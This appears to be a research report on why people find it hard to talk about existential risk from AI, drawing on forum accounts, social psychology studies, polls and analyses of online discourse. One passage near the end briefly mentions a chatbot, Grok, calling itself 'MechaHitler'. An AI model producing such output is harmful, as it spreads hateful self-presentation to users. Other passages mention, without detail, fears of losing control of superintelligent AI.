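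Another forum member had struggled to raise the subject with colleagues and friends without seeming obsessive, and thought the resulting conversations were half-baked. Both writers worried about their own standing as well as the message. Unlike a stranger, who can walk away after sounding eccentric, the student will still have a relationship with their mother and may need her support for the career in question.

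One person who answered the student guessed, without survey data, that a direct explanation of the risk excites about 20% of people and frightens the other 80%. That person advised telling relatives and most academics that you work on making AI safe and fair, and mentioning catastrophe as one example among several, which is a common practice. A relative who hears this may picture software that discriminates against job applicants. If many people in the field describe their work this way, their families will hear much less about extinction than the field's own opinions would suggest.

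At Passover 2026, a grant-maker who works on AI risk wrote their family a letter about how quickly AI might change their lives. They had been in the job for a couple of years, but it was only in the previous few months that they had started to feel, rather than just think, that AI might soon transform the world. The change had been painful, and it seemed wrong to have normal conversations with people they loved without mentioning this possibility. Their employer later published the letter for general readers.

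A letter lets the writer choose the words and lets relatives react in private, at their own speed. The grant-maker explained why they wrote the letter but not how the family took it. Other forum members responded warmly, and one said they had recently ruined Greek Easter. Although people on the forum are used to the subject, some readers thought the letter's timescale was too short, and one offered to bet up to $10,000 that AI would not transform the world so soon.

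### Reassurance

Ulanoff's friend, who works in banking, brought up AI herself over drinks with half a dozen people who had known one another since school. She asked him when AI would take over, when people would become too attached to it and when somebody might love a robot. They talked for about half an hour. He could not honestly tell her that AI would spare jobs such as basic writing, managing accounts and customer service, and he could not think of an argument that nobody would ever love a machine.

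She and Ulanoff agreed that they would probably be old by the time AI took command, and that their worry was for their children. She had once told her child that they could love anyone they wanted except a robot, and it no longer seemed like a joke. At the end of the evening she told another friend that Ulanoff had made her feel better, but when asked whether he really had, she laughed and said no. By Ulanoff's account, she was alarmed but also fascinated, and had kept asking questions.

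When a friend asks Häggström what he has been doing lately, he describes humanity's prospects bleakly because he refuses to make them sound better than he thinks they are. The friend doesn't believe in the danger, which would affect them both, but becomes kinder as the description gets bleaker. Häggström doesn't want comfort. The kindness annoys him because he senses that the friend is trying to fix his state of mind, though he feels rather bad about being annoyed.

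He has tried three ways of dealing with this, and is happy with none of them:

- He changes the subject. This keeps the conversation pleasant, but he thinks the matter too important to drop for the sake of convenience.
- He ignores the sympathy and talks about what governments could do. The friend, who doesn't think there is anything to solve, then asks about China, Trump and market forces.
- He says openly that they are talking past each other, and that the friend has as much reason as he does to look for a solution. At least one conversation turned sour when he did this.

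A reader objected that the third approach assumes what the friend disputes. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to accept that they are both in it. Häggström agreed that the remark seldom helps, but said he usually makes it after he and the friend have begun to discuss the risk as if it were real.

He also imagined himself in the friend's position, with a deeply religious person who feared that a sibling would go to hell for being in a same-sex relationship asking him for advice that assumed hell exists. He thought he would struggle not to be condescending, so he didn't blame his friends much, though he suspected that their condescension was most of what bothered him. Their kindness may have been entirely sincere, but it is difficult to comfort someone about a danger you think is imaginary without letting your disbelief show.

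### What each side knows

People often come to these conversations with very different experience of AI. About half of American adults do not use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center (2026), while someone who works on AI risk may have followed the technology for years. Views also differ by age. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of Americans aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. With a gap of 13 points, there are still many families in which a grandparent is more worried than a grandchild.

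Knowing more doesn't necessarily give the speaker better answers. Häggström considers the questions about China and market forces valid and extremely difficult. A moderately clever friend can keep raising them until Häggström clearly has no feasible plan. The friend may then conclude that the subject is a waste of time without having discussed whether the risk is real, though the lack of a good plan is no evidence that the danger is small.

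Ulanoff knew much more about technology than his friend, which made him less reassuring. He usually explains a frightening product by breaking it into parts that people can understand. This failed with AI, which seemed to him to have no clear beginning or end and to improve every three to six months. He remembered a robotics executive telling him not to expect humanoid robots like those in *Star Wars* before 2050, then realised that the conversation was old and the executive might have changed his mind.

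Sometimes the listener is better informed than the person raising the subject. One forum member discussed AI risk with an open-minded philosophy professor who raised many doubts. Some of these depended on whether objective moral truths exist, since a very intelligent system might discover them and behave well. The forum member had answers, but each needed a long discussion, and the question about morality remained open. The professor took the risk somewhat seriously but was not especially concerned, partly because students and colleagues had been trying to convince him of strange things for years.

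This account was a reply to someone who thought that people who deny any risk mostly do so for emotional reasons. The professor objected to the argument itself, and soothing his feelings would not have answered his objections. Some listeners probably avoid the idea because it frightens them, but a speaker who assumes this of everyone will overlook those who understood the case and found it weak.

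### Listeners who are tired or distressed

Talker Research (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults online that March, and 54% said they were "getting tired of hearing" about AI. Only 30% had a negative view of AI, so at least 24% were tired of hearing about it without viewing it negatively. The question didn't distinguish between sources, so people may have been more tired of hearing about AI from advertisements, employers and the news than from their relatives.

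Writers who expect AI to come up at family gatherings tend to expect the conversation to go badly. A column excerpted in Briefly's *Face it, AI will come up at Thanksgiving dinner* predicts that the guests will include a chatbot enthusiast, someone who boasts of never having used one and someone who recounts catching an AI in a mistake. Newcomer, a newsletter about the technology industry, told its readers that they would be the "designated explainer" at the table. It called subjects such as the AI financial bubble and the environmental effects of data centres "bummers", and offered to help readers steer relatives towards comfort and stability, roughly as Häggström's friends do with him.

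In *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table*, an NPR segment broadcast the day before the holiday, the technology journalists Roose and Newton (2026) discussed how relatives can have a "productive, fact-based conversation" about AI. Broadcasters evidently expected many families to talk about AI, but nobody has measured how many did, or whether their conversations went beyond chatbots and jobs.

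Some people find the subject distressing enough to discuss it with a therapist. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who told The New York Times that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Discussing fears about AI had become a regular part of her work, even with clients outside the technology industry. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote of "techistential dread", the dizzying uncertainty about whether a new advance will help people or harm them. These are clinicians' impressions of people in therapy, who are not typical of the public, and people in Silicon Valley hear more about AI than most.

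Therapists also see patients whose problems involve the chatbots they use now. In a survey of psychologists reported by Scientific American, more than a third of those whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship said that these patients depended on it to some degree, and 15% reported delusional thinking associated with its use. A figure for "AI problems in therapy" that included these patients would be a poor measure of fear of the future.

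Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) reported that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. Thriveworks sells therapy, so it has an interest in the result. The figure covers every kind of anxiety about AI. Its therapists suggest keeping a journal, challenging negative thoughts and focusing on human experiences.

Challenging a negative thought is good advice for someone who has exaggerated a danger. Häggström thinks he has judged the danger correctly, so the advice would sound to him like his friends' sympathy. He accepts that he might feel better if he thought about AI less, but says this would not reduce the risk. The grant-maker, who also believes in the danger, wrote openly about struggling with it and hoped the letter would help others who wanted to talk to people they love.

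## Social psychology: why these conversations are uncomfortable

Psychologists have several theories that could explain why the student feared sounding like a member of a doomsday cult, or why Häggström's friends would rather comfort him than discuss the danger. Some are about what people expect others to think of them, and others are about the danger itself, which may be too frightening or too remote to think about. Researchers have tested nearly all of these theories on other topics, such as climate change and government surveillance, so most of the evidence applies to AI only by analogy.

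### The spiral of silence

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them, because they fear isolation. They watch for signs of what others think, especially on controversial or morally charged subjects. Each person who goes quiet makes their opinion look rarer, which discourages others who hold it. She called this the spiral of silence.

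Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (2014) tested the theory by asking about Edward Snowden's 2013 leak. Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, had revealed that the government was collecting records of Americans' phone calls and emails. Americans were divided over whether the leak served the public interest (about half) or harmed it (44%). In a survey of 1,801 adults, 86% were willing to discuss the affair in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it on those sites.

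People were more willing to talk when they thought their audience agreed with them. Compared with people who didn't expect agreement, those who did had 2.92 times the odds of joining a conversation at work, 1.90 times the odds at a family dinner and 1.42 times the odds at a restaurant with friends. If half of those who didn't expect agreement would speak in each setting, about 74% of those who did would speak at work, 66% at the family dinner and 59% at the restaurant.

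These figures describe what people thought they would do, and they don't establish that expecting disagreement causes silence. Talkative people may have found out that their colleagues agree with them. Pew didn't ask people why they would keep quiet, but it found that those who felt well informed, felt strongly or were very interested were more willing to speak.

The link looks weaker when many such studies are pooled. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Jörg Matthes and colleagues, found a correlation of about 0.1 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. If half of a group feel supported and half of the group speak up, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of the rest.

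An effect of that size could keep some people from mentioning AI risk, but it could hardly explain a general silence. The theory also assumes that people have some idea of what their listeners think. The student had probably never heard their mother's opinion of existential risk, because most families have never discussed it. Where most people take the risk seriously, as in much of the effective altruism community, the same pressure may lead sceptics to play down their doubts. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) applies the theory to Reddit, looking for opinions that forum members consider acceptable but don't feel comfortable posting.

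### Pluralistic ignorance

A spiral of silence can begin with people who correctly believe they are in the minority. In pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) gives the example of students after a difficult lecture. Each is confused, sees nobody asking a question, and concludes that everybody else understood.

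Lütz and Wardil built a mathematical model of how one person might break such a silence. Everyone in a group of G people starts silent, and then each in turn either does what they privately want or copies the others. Someone who copies speaks with probability (n/G)^(1–γ), where n is the number who have already spoken and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence a few speakers have. In a group of 20 with γ at 0.9, a copier who has heard one person speak joins in with probability (1/20)^0.1, or about 74%. With γ at 0.5, this falls to 22%. When the simulated people copied one another too often, hardly anyone went first, and those who had wanted to speak eventually stopped wanting to. Nobody has estimated γ for conversations at a family dinner, so the model shows only that one speaker could make a large difference or almost none.

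The best evidence that misjudging others leads to silence comes from climate change. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) began with a pilot study of 89 students at Pennsylvania State University, only 30% of whom realised that most of their fellow students were concerned about the climate. The researchers then asked 305 students who did not doubt climate change to imagine working on a group project in the library when the talk turns to the weather, and to say whether they would bring up climate change.

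Students answered on a scale from –2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who knew that most students were concerned about climate change were slightly reluctant, averaging –0.23, while those who thought most students doubted it averaged –0.85. Students who thought that others were indifferent or polarised scored in between, but did not differ significantly from the first group.

Geiger and Swim also asked students how they expected to come across. Those who thought others were doubtful expected to seem less competent, but no less warm or likeable. Expecting to seem less competent accounted for only about 0.09 points of the 0.62-point gap in willingness to talk, so most of the gap must have other causes. Students' beliefs about the American public, unlike their beliefs about fellow students, had no measurable link with their willingness to talk.

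A second study tested cause and effect. The researchers had 194 students in classrooms vote with electronic clickers on how concerned they were about climate change, then showed them a graph of what appeared to be the class's results. The researchers had actually made the graph beforehand, and they decided at random whether each class saw a concerned or an unconcerned majority. They then announced a group discussion of climate change. Both students who doubted climate change and those who worried about it were more willing to take part when the graph showed that others agreed with them. Telling students that concern was rising or falling made no difference.

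If AI works the same way, a national poll may do little to ease a particular conversation. A student who reads that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI and human survival still doesn't know what her flatmates think. The finding about competence should apply fairly well to ordinary people, since AI is at least as technical as climate science and they may fear a question they can't answer. It fits the first-hand accounts less well, because most of the writers knew more than their listeners and were afraid of seeming obsessive or strange.

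The misjudgement can be very large. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults what percentage of the country worried about climate change and what percentage supported particular policies. They compared the guesses with polls from the same year that described the policies the same way.

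| Opinion | Actual share of Americans | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

On each question, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low. People in every state and supporters of both parties did so, though Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats'. People were no better at judging their own state than the whole country. Some of the error could come from respondents who didn't know and answered 50%, but this can't explain averages below 50% when the true figures are above it.

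Sparkman and colleagues suggest several sources for the error, including news coverage that gives too much time to people who deny climate change. They also say that perceptions of public opinion tend to lag behind actual opinion, particularly when opinion has changed recently and policy has not. Americans' view of AI has become much more negative since 2021 and Congress has passed little in response, so a similar lag would not be surprising.

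An invented example shows how such a gap could sustain itself. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in an office worry about losing control of advanced AI, but staff guess, on average, that only 25 do. Only five of the worried people mention it. Of the other 40, 20 speak freely because they assume most colleagues agree with them. Someone who listens to every conversation hears 25 opinions, of which five (20%) express worry, and this seems to confirm the false guess. If the firm then published a staff survey and another 20 worried people spoke up, 25 of the 45 opinions (56%) would express worry.

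No study seems to have measured the gap between actual and perceived public concern about AI risk. A pollster could do this cheaply by asking Quinnipiac's question about human survival and then asking respondents what percentage of Americans would call themselves concerned.

The closest evidence comes from *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), which reports an online survey and three laboratory experiments with 1,070 participants in total. People consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. If people make the same error about the future of AI, a worried person may overestimate how many others share the worry. They may not make the same error, because views on using AI differ from views on its future. Someone could think their colleagues are less keen on chatbots than they are, and also less afraid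 of superintelligence. But campaigners can't assume there is a hidden majority worried about AI, like the one that supports climate policy.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument about why people stay calm about AI. As Grace (2021) restates it, people generally don't act on a risk if others might judge them for showing fear, and they mistake this embarrassment for uncertainty about the danger. On this view, they need a signal, like a fire alarm, that makes it socially acceptable to react. Grace accepts that shame about fear may make the public slower and more cautious than it should be, but objects that people worry about many uncertain dangers and act on them without any such signal.

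### Death, exponential growth and distance from daily life

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction meet resistance even in private, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. All three claims come from general psychology, and the paper doesn't test any of them directly on AI.

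The claim about death draws on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to their self-esteem and the values of their culture. In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a few minutes of distraction, everyone rates the writer of an essay that criticises the United States. The theory predicts that Americans who have just written about death will rate the writer more harshly, because they are defending their worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and that most will then dismiss it.

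The evidence for the effect looks weaker now than it did at first. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of 277 experiments that found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted responses. A later meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.17. After adjusting for unpublished failures and for researchers' freedom to choose among analyses, it found that the effect on defence of one's worldview was no longer robust.

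The most demanding test was Many Labs 4, in which more than a dozen laboratories repeated a central 1994 experiment on reminders of death. Some followed advice from the original researchers and others worked out the details themselves, but neither group reproduced the effect. *Are we truly special and unique?* reports a failed replication of another well-known experiment on reminders of death, with Spanish participants. Its reanalysis of older studies suggests that they overestimated the effect.

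Treger and colleagues also failed to find the effect in five studies, although they had expected to. They had wanted to extend it, in one case by comparing thoughts of one's own death with thoughts of the end of the world. That comparison would have been directly relevant to AI, but the basic effect never appeared. They don't reject the theory, and suggest that online recruitment, their methods or changes in society might explain the result.

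The failed replications remove much of the support for the claim that reminders of death make people cling to their existing views, but they don't show that people are happy to talk about death. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research on cancer patients and relatives who avoid such conversations, which is closer to what happened in the first-hand accounts. However, unlike relatives who know the cancer is real, Häggström's friends don't believe in the danger from AI, so they have little reason to avoid thinking about it.

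In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, described by Neuroscience News, headlines about existential risk from AI also made people more concerned about catastrophe, which we wouldn't expect if most readers dismissed them. Trippenbach and colleagues mention another case that counts against their argument, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that made nuclear weapons more salient. They say it succeeded because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, a personal connection can overcome reluctance to think about death, and that reluctance can't be as strong a barrier as the paper suggests.

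Exponential growth bias has stronger experimental support. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every six months, going from 1 to 4 in the first year. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 3 a year would predict 16 after five years, but ten doublings bring it to 1,024. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias made this kind of mistake. They think the bias makes scenarios such as "AI 2027" feel unrealistic, because readers don't see how quickly AI that improves AI could advance.

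The bias can explain only some of the disbelief. A reader may follow the arithmetic and still expect shortages of chips, electricity or data to slow progress. That disagreement is about technology and needs a different answer. People can also worry about the speed of AI without forecasting it, as most of AP-NORC's respondents did. And the bias has little to do with why a conversation is uncomfortable, since a person who thinks a scenario is unrealistic might find it dull or funny.

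In memory experiments, people remembered information better after relating it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this idea of personal reference to engagement with political issues. Nobody has experienced losing control to a superintelligence, and the familiar images of it come from films such as *The Terminator*, which make it seem like a story about supervillains. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot without drawing on films.

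The extension is plausible, but remembering a word better is very different from wanting a law. Existential risk came last among the six themes in the paper's ranking of messages. All three explanations would predict this, so the ranking can't show which of them is right. People may also supply the personal connection themselves, as Ulanoff's friend did when she moved from AI taking command to what it would mean for her child, and kept asking questions.

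### Identity

People may also choose a view of AI because of what it says about them. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) writes that he is strongly drawn to beliefs by "the type of guy I'd be" if he held them. He is cheerful, likes markets and thinks technology has made life far better, so he is attracted to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering anyone's survival. When he walks past his local bookshop in Washington, its normality seems to make him feel safe from the catastrophes he has been reading about.

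Masley doesn't think this is an adult way to form a belief. He points out that the same impulses would have led him to play down both world wars before they happened. He did resist them shortly before his school closed in the Covid pandemic, when he began telling his pupils to take their belongings home every day while most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea. He suspects that many others have the same impulses, but his essay is evidence about one unusually candid person. Identity can also make people more inclined to believe in the danger. Someone who likes seeing through official reassurance might enjoy being the person who knows that the world is about to end.

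Some evidence links temperament to opinions about AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely people tended to be more favourable about AI's large-scale impact. This fits Masley's account, but cheerful people might expect good things of AI because they expect good things in general, rather than out of concern for their image.

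Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that North Americans' beliefs about the economic effects of AI tend to follow existing political divisions. Party differences over the danger to humanity may be more recent. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 survey in which 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and apprehension about AI was fairly similar in the two parties. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap may not have grown as much as this comparison suggests. A gap also doesn't show that people adopt a view because their party holds it. To test that, researchers could describe the same safety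 law to everyone and randomly vary which party they name as its supporter.

A belief that marks someone as a certain kind of person is harder to admit when the label for such people is unflattering. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists fears people have about admitting they are worried about AI: ridicule, career damage, and being called a "doomer" or a member of a cult. It quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". PauseAI is well placed to know what its members have heard, but it also treats much of the public's disbelief as denial, and thinks people call AI safety a cult mainly because this is comforting. By that reasoning, every objection is a sign of denial, even one from a philosophy professor who understood the arguments and found them weak.

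Research on climate change offers only limited support for the idea that fear of being labelled keeps people quiet. Geiger and Swim cite earlier work in which people described those alarmed about the climate as "whiny" and "nagging", so the stereotype exists. But in their own research, students who expected a doubtful audience were more afraid of looking incompetent, and no more afraid than other students of looking alarmist. "Doomer" may be a worse insult than "alarmist", but nobody seems to have tested whether people who fear being called one talk less about AI.

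### Wrong forecasts of awkwardness

Some of the discomfort may come from anticipating the conversation. *Overly Shallow?* (Michael Kardas, Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley, 2022) reports a series of experiments in which people, mostly strangers, discussed personal questions such as when they had last cried in front of someone. Participants predicted how awkward the conversation would be and how close they would feel to their partner, then reported afterwards how it had gone. Deep conversations were less awkward than people had expected and brought them closer together. Participants misjudged them partly because they underestimated how much the other person would care about what they had to say.

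People who make this mistake rarely discover it because they avoid the conversations that would correct it. The student, for example, was relieved to drop the subject even though the mother's questions were sensible.

Conversations about AI risk differ from those in the experiments in important ways. In the experiments, strangers took turns revealing something about themselves, and neither was trying to persuade the other. Someone warning about extinction does most of the talking and asks the listener to accept something unpleasant about their own future. Strangers also risk less than relatives, who will meet again. Häggström bases his gloomy expectations on conversations he has had.

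Research on politics is a closer comparison, since beliefs about AI can also divide friends. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) studied people who had moved away from their own side's views. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs*, reports that such people expect their political peers to judge them more harshly than those peers actually do, and tend to hide the change. An engineer at an AI company who has begun to worry about human extinction could likewise be overestimating how harshly her colleagues would judge her.

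It would be straightforward to test this with conversations about AI. Researchers could ask pairs of friends to predict how a conversation about the future of AI would go, randomly assign half the pairs to have it and the other half to discuss something else, and then question both friends in each pair.

### Evidence from AI and the new majorities

Researchers have tested few of these mechanisms on AI. They have measured how people misjudge one another's attitudes to AI, but only for positive attitudes and willingness to use it. The headline experiments provide indirect evidence about the avoidance of death, and the surveys of party and personality are consistent with the identity explanation but do not establish it. The evidence for the spiral of silence, exponential growth bias, the need for personal reference and misjudged awkwardness comes from research on other subjects.

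The recent polls weaken the argument about death most. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the public "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message of existential risk. Yet most Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about that risk. They didn't reject the idea when they heard it, though answering a pollster takes only a few seconds, and some may still prefer not to think about it for longer.

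Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people hold a view without realising that most others share it. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans thought in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In the climate studies, people underestimated this kind of consensus. The agreement across parties is also evidence against the view that party identity settles what people think about regulation. Publicity about the polls might correct any misjudgement, but years of similar publicity have not done so for climate change. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2026, Vol. I* (2026) found that most Americans were concerned about the climate but didn't realise how many others were.

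Whether people who worry about extinction are in the minority depends on how worried they are. Only about a third of Americans gave one of the strongest answers in the autumn polls, and *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, the study that Hedrih describes, found that most people disagreed with extreme pessimism about AI. Someone who is very frightened of extinction and thinks most people aren't is therefore correct, so there is no pluralistic ignorance to dispel, and the spiral of silence would still apply. Someone who is only somewhat concerned has much less reason to keep quiet, since nearly three in four potential listeners are at least as worried.

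## Observation of online discussion about AI risk

Posts, comments, searches and viewing figures record what people do unprompted, whereas polls record their answers to questions. In studies of this material, most online talk about AI concerns its present effects rather than extinction, and the forums devoted to arguing about AI are unusually hostile. Inferring public opinion from this material is much harder, because most people never post, and a view or a search doesn't show what the person concluded.

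### How much of the discussion concerns catastrophe

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most careful count, based on 31,252 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles that reported some harm and sorted the harms into seven categories. Its classifications closely matched the researchers' on a test batch of 300.

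Social, economic and environmental harms, such as growing inequality, appeared in 25% of the articles in Israel, 45% in South Africa and between those figures elsewhere. Safety failures appeared in 21% of articles in Israel, 20% in the United States and fewer elsewhere. The share about losing control of AI must be smaller, because this category also includes complaints that a chatbot's guardrails break easily. Within this category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones about AI that doesn't work properly. But Allaham and colleagues support this with examples rather than counts, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

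*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, warnings made up a larger share of news coverage of AI, and journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which ones. Readers could take the term to mean job losses or human extinction.

Discussion on Reddit is similarly scattered. One forum member collected posts from February 2026 with 40 search terms and used software to group 6,374 of them by meaning. The posts fell into 23 topics, including jobs, regulation, trust in AI companies and machine consciousness, and the largest topic held only about a tenth of the posts. Anger was strongest in the topics of job losses, AI-generated spam and cheating in schools. However, jobs were bound to appear because "AI replace jobs" was one of the search terms.

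Other researchers chose forums rather than search terms, and that choice also determines much of what they find. *AI as a threat* (2025) studied 72 occupational forums, for workers from actuaries to firefighters, and found people worrying about their jobs while increasingly using AI at work. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) drew its 14 themes from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, whose members had mostly joined because something about AI already troubled them. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found a mixture of fascination and fear in the titles and descriptions of YouTube videos. Creators write titles to attract clicks, so the titles are better evidence of what creators think will draw viewers than of what viewers believe. There seems to be no research on TikTok.

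None of this work gives a clear figure for how much online discussion is about extinction, and all of it predates September 2026, when the subject briefly dominated X.

### The camps and how they treat each other

Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, mapped the people who discuss AI most on X. They started from about 50 hand-picked accounts and added others according to who followed whom, leaving out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. An AI model then summarised the views of about 740 accounts from 400,000 posts and grouped the summaries into five camps:

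- People who think that advanced AI could be catastrophic but that good institutions and engineering can make it safe.
- People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium.
- People who want to build AI as capable as humans quickly, and treat safety as an engineering problem to solve along the way.
- Supporters of open-source AI, who worry most about a few companies controlling the technology.
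- Sceptics who think that today's methods won't produce such AI and that its present harms deserve more attention.

The first two camps take the risk of catastrophe seriously but want very different policies. These are insiders' views, since an account had to post a lot about AI and be well connected to be included.

To study a wider public, the same project compared Bluesky, whose users lean left, with Truth Social, whose users lean right. GPT-5 extracted some 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each. Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as overhyped and ridiculed worries about safety. Truth Social users were more divided, and some cited Yudkowsky and Soares in good faith. Both groups distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance.

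The project reported that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. A reader noted that the project's graph seemed to label the 64% "somewhat negative". Dupuis agreed that this was worth raising and called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", but was confident that praise for AI is very rare on Bluesky. GPT-5 also sometimes took sarcasm literally, a serious weakness on a platform where people mock what they disagree with.

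*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of hostility. The team gathered 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2026, and kept about 336,000 after cleaning. Twenty-one of the subreddits exist to support, oppose or argue about AI, and the other four, such as r/ChatGPT, cover AI in general. A language model labelled a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. On 766 posts that people had labelled, the model caught 79% of the toxic ones, and 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic.

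In the partisan subreddits, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The toxicity rate did not differ significantly between pro-AI (35.6%) and anti-AI (29.1%) subreddits. In the pro-AI subreddits, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. In the anti-AI subreddits, 46.5% attacked people who support it, and many of the rest attacked AI systems or companies. Most toxic posts in the general subreddits also attacked AI systems or companies.

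Big news increased the number of posts but not the proportion that were toxic. In March 2025, when a new image generator in ChatGPT set off a craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, posts in the partisan forums rose by 141%. The toxic share stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April.

We can learn little from these results about arguments over extinction, because much of the quarrel is about art and AI-generated "slop", and r/AIDangers supplied only 1,467 of the 64,776 partisan posts, or about 2%. The study also left out comments, where much of the arguing probably happens. It does suggest that someone who visits one of these forums to ask about AI risk will find the two sides insulting each other.

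In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025, revised September 2026) analysed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often feature AI researchers. They used language models to break each guest's case into a conclusion and the premises behind it. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then used the models to pair optimists with pessimists and look for the premises on which each pair disagreed.

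About 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that well-behaved systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to rewrite themselves and the first failure to be irreversible.

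Fridman's podcast guests are not typical, and they may not state their real reasons on air. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements now based on forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which evidence can't settle. This may already have happened in the forums that Zhang and colleagues studied, where people attack each other more than the technology.

### People who keep quiet

Counting posts misses the opinions that people decide not to post. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* measured this with 439 survey responses from members of twelve political subreddits. A language model proposed controversial topics for each subreddit, and members confirmed that the topics were acceptable to discuss there. Participants then said what they thought, what they believed most members thought, and whether they would post their own view.

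People who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote a post that expressed their view. People were more willing to voice a minority opinion in subreddits they considered diverse, and less willing in strictly moderated ones. The researchers had expected moderation to help by protecting people from abuse.

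Suppose that 40 of a forum's 100 members take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, 60 don't, and everyone knows which side is larger. At these rates, about 11 of the 40 and 33 of the 60 would post. Someone reading the forum would conclude that 25% of members take the risk seriously, when 40% do. The same study found a real gap of this kind on r/politics, where 74.4% of shared links leaned liberal but 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal.

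None of the topics was chosen to test AI risk, so the findings apply to it only by analogy, and the figures reflect what people said they would do. But if Bluesky users expect ridicule for worrying about superintelligence, the lack of worried posts there is poor evidence that few users are worried. Posts in r/AIDangers could instead make members seem more worried than they are, because those who think the danger is exaggerated may stay silent.

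Reddit has other faults as a sample of the public. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new chatbots, warns that these users are probably more technical than other people and quicker to adopt new products, and that AI may have written some of the posts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) also uses Reddit, but treats posts about harm from AI as "partial, distributed and noisy traces" rather than as a measure of how common the harm is. Researchers can use posts to discover worries that no pollster has thought to ask about, but they need a random sample to find out how many people share them.

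### Audience figures for films about AI risk

Long videos are the best documented form of online outreach, mainly because 80,000 Hours has published detailed figures for its channel AI in Context. The first film tells the story of the AI 2027 scenario. The second is about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, and the episode in which it called itself "MechaHitler". ChanaMessinger gave these figures in December 2025:

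| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
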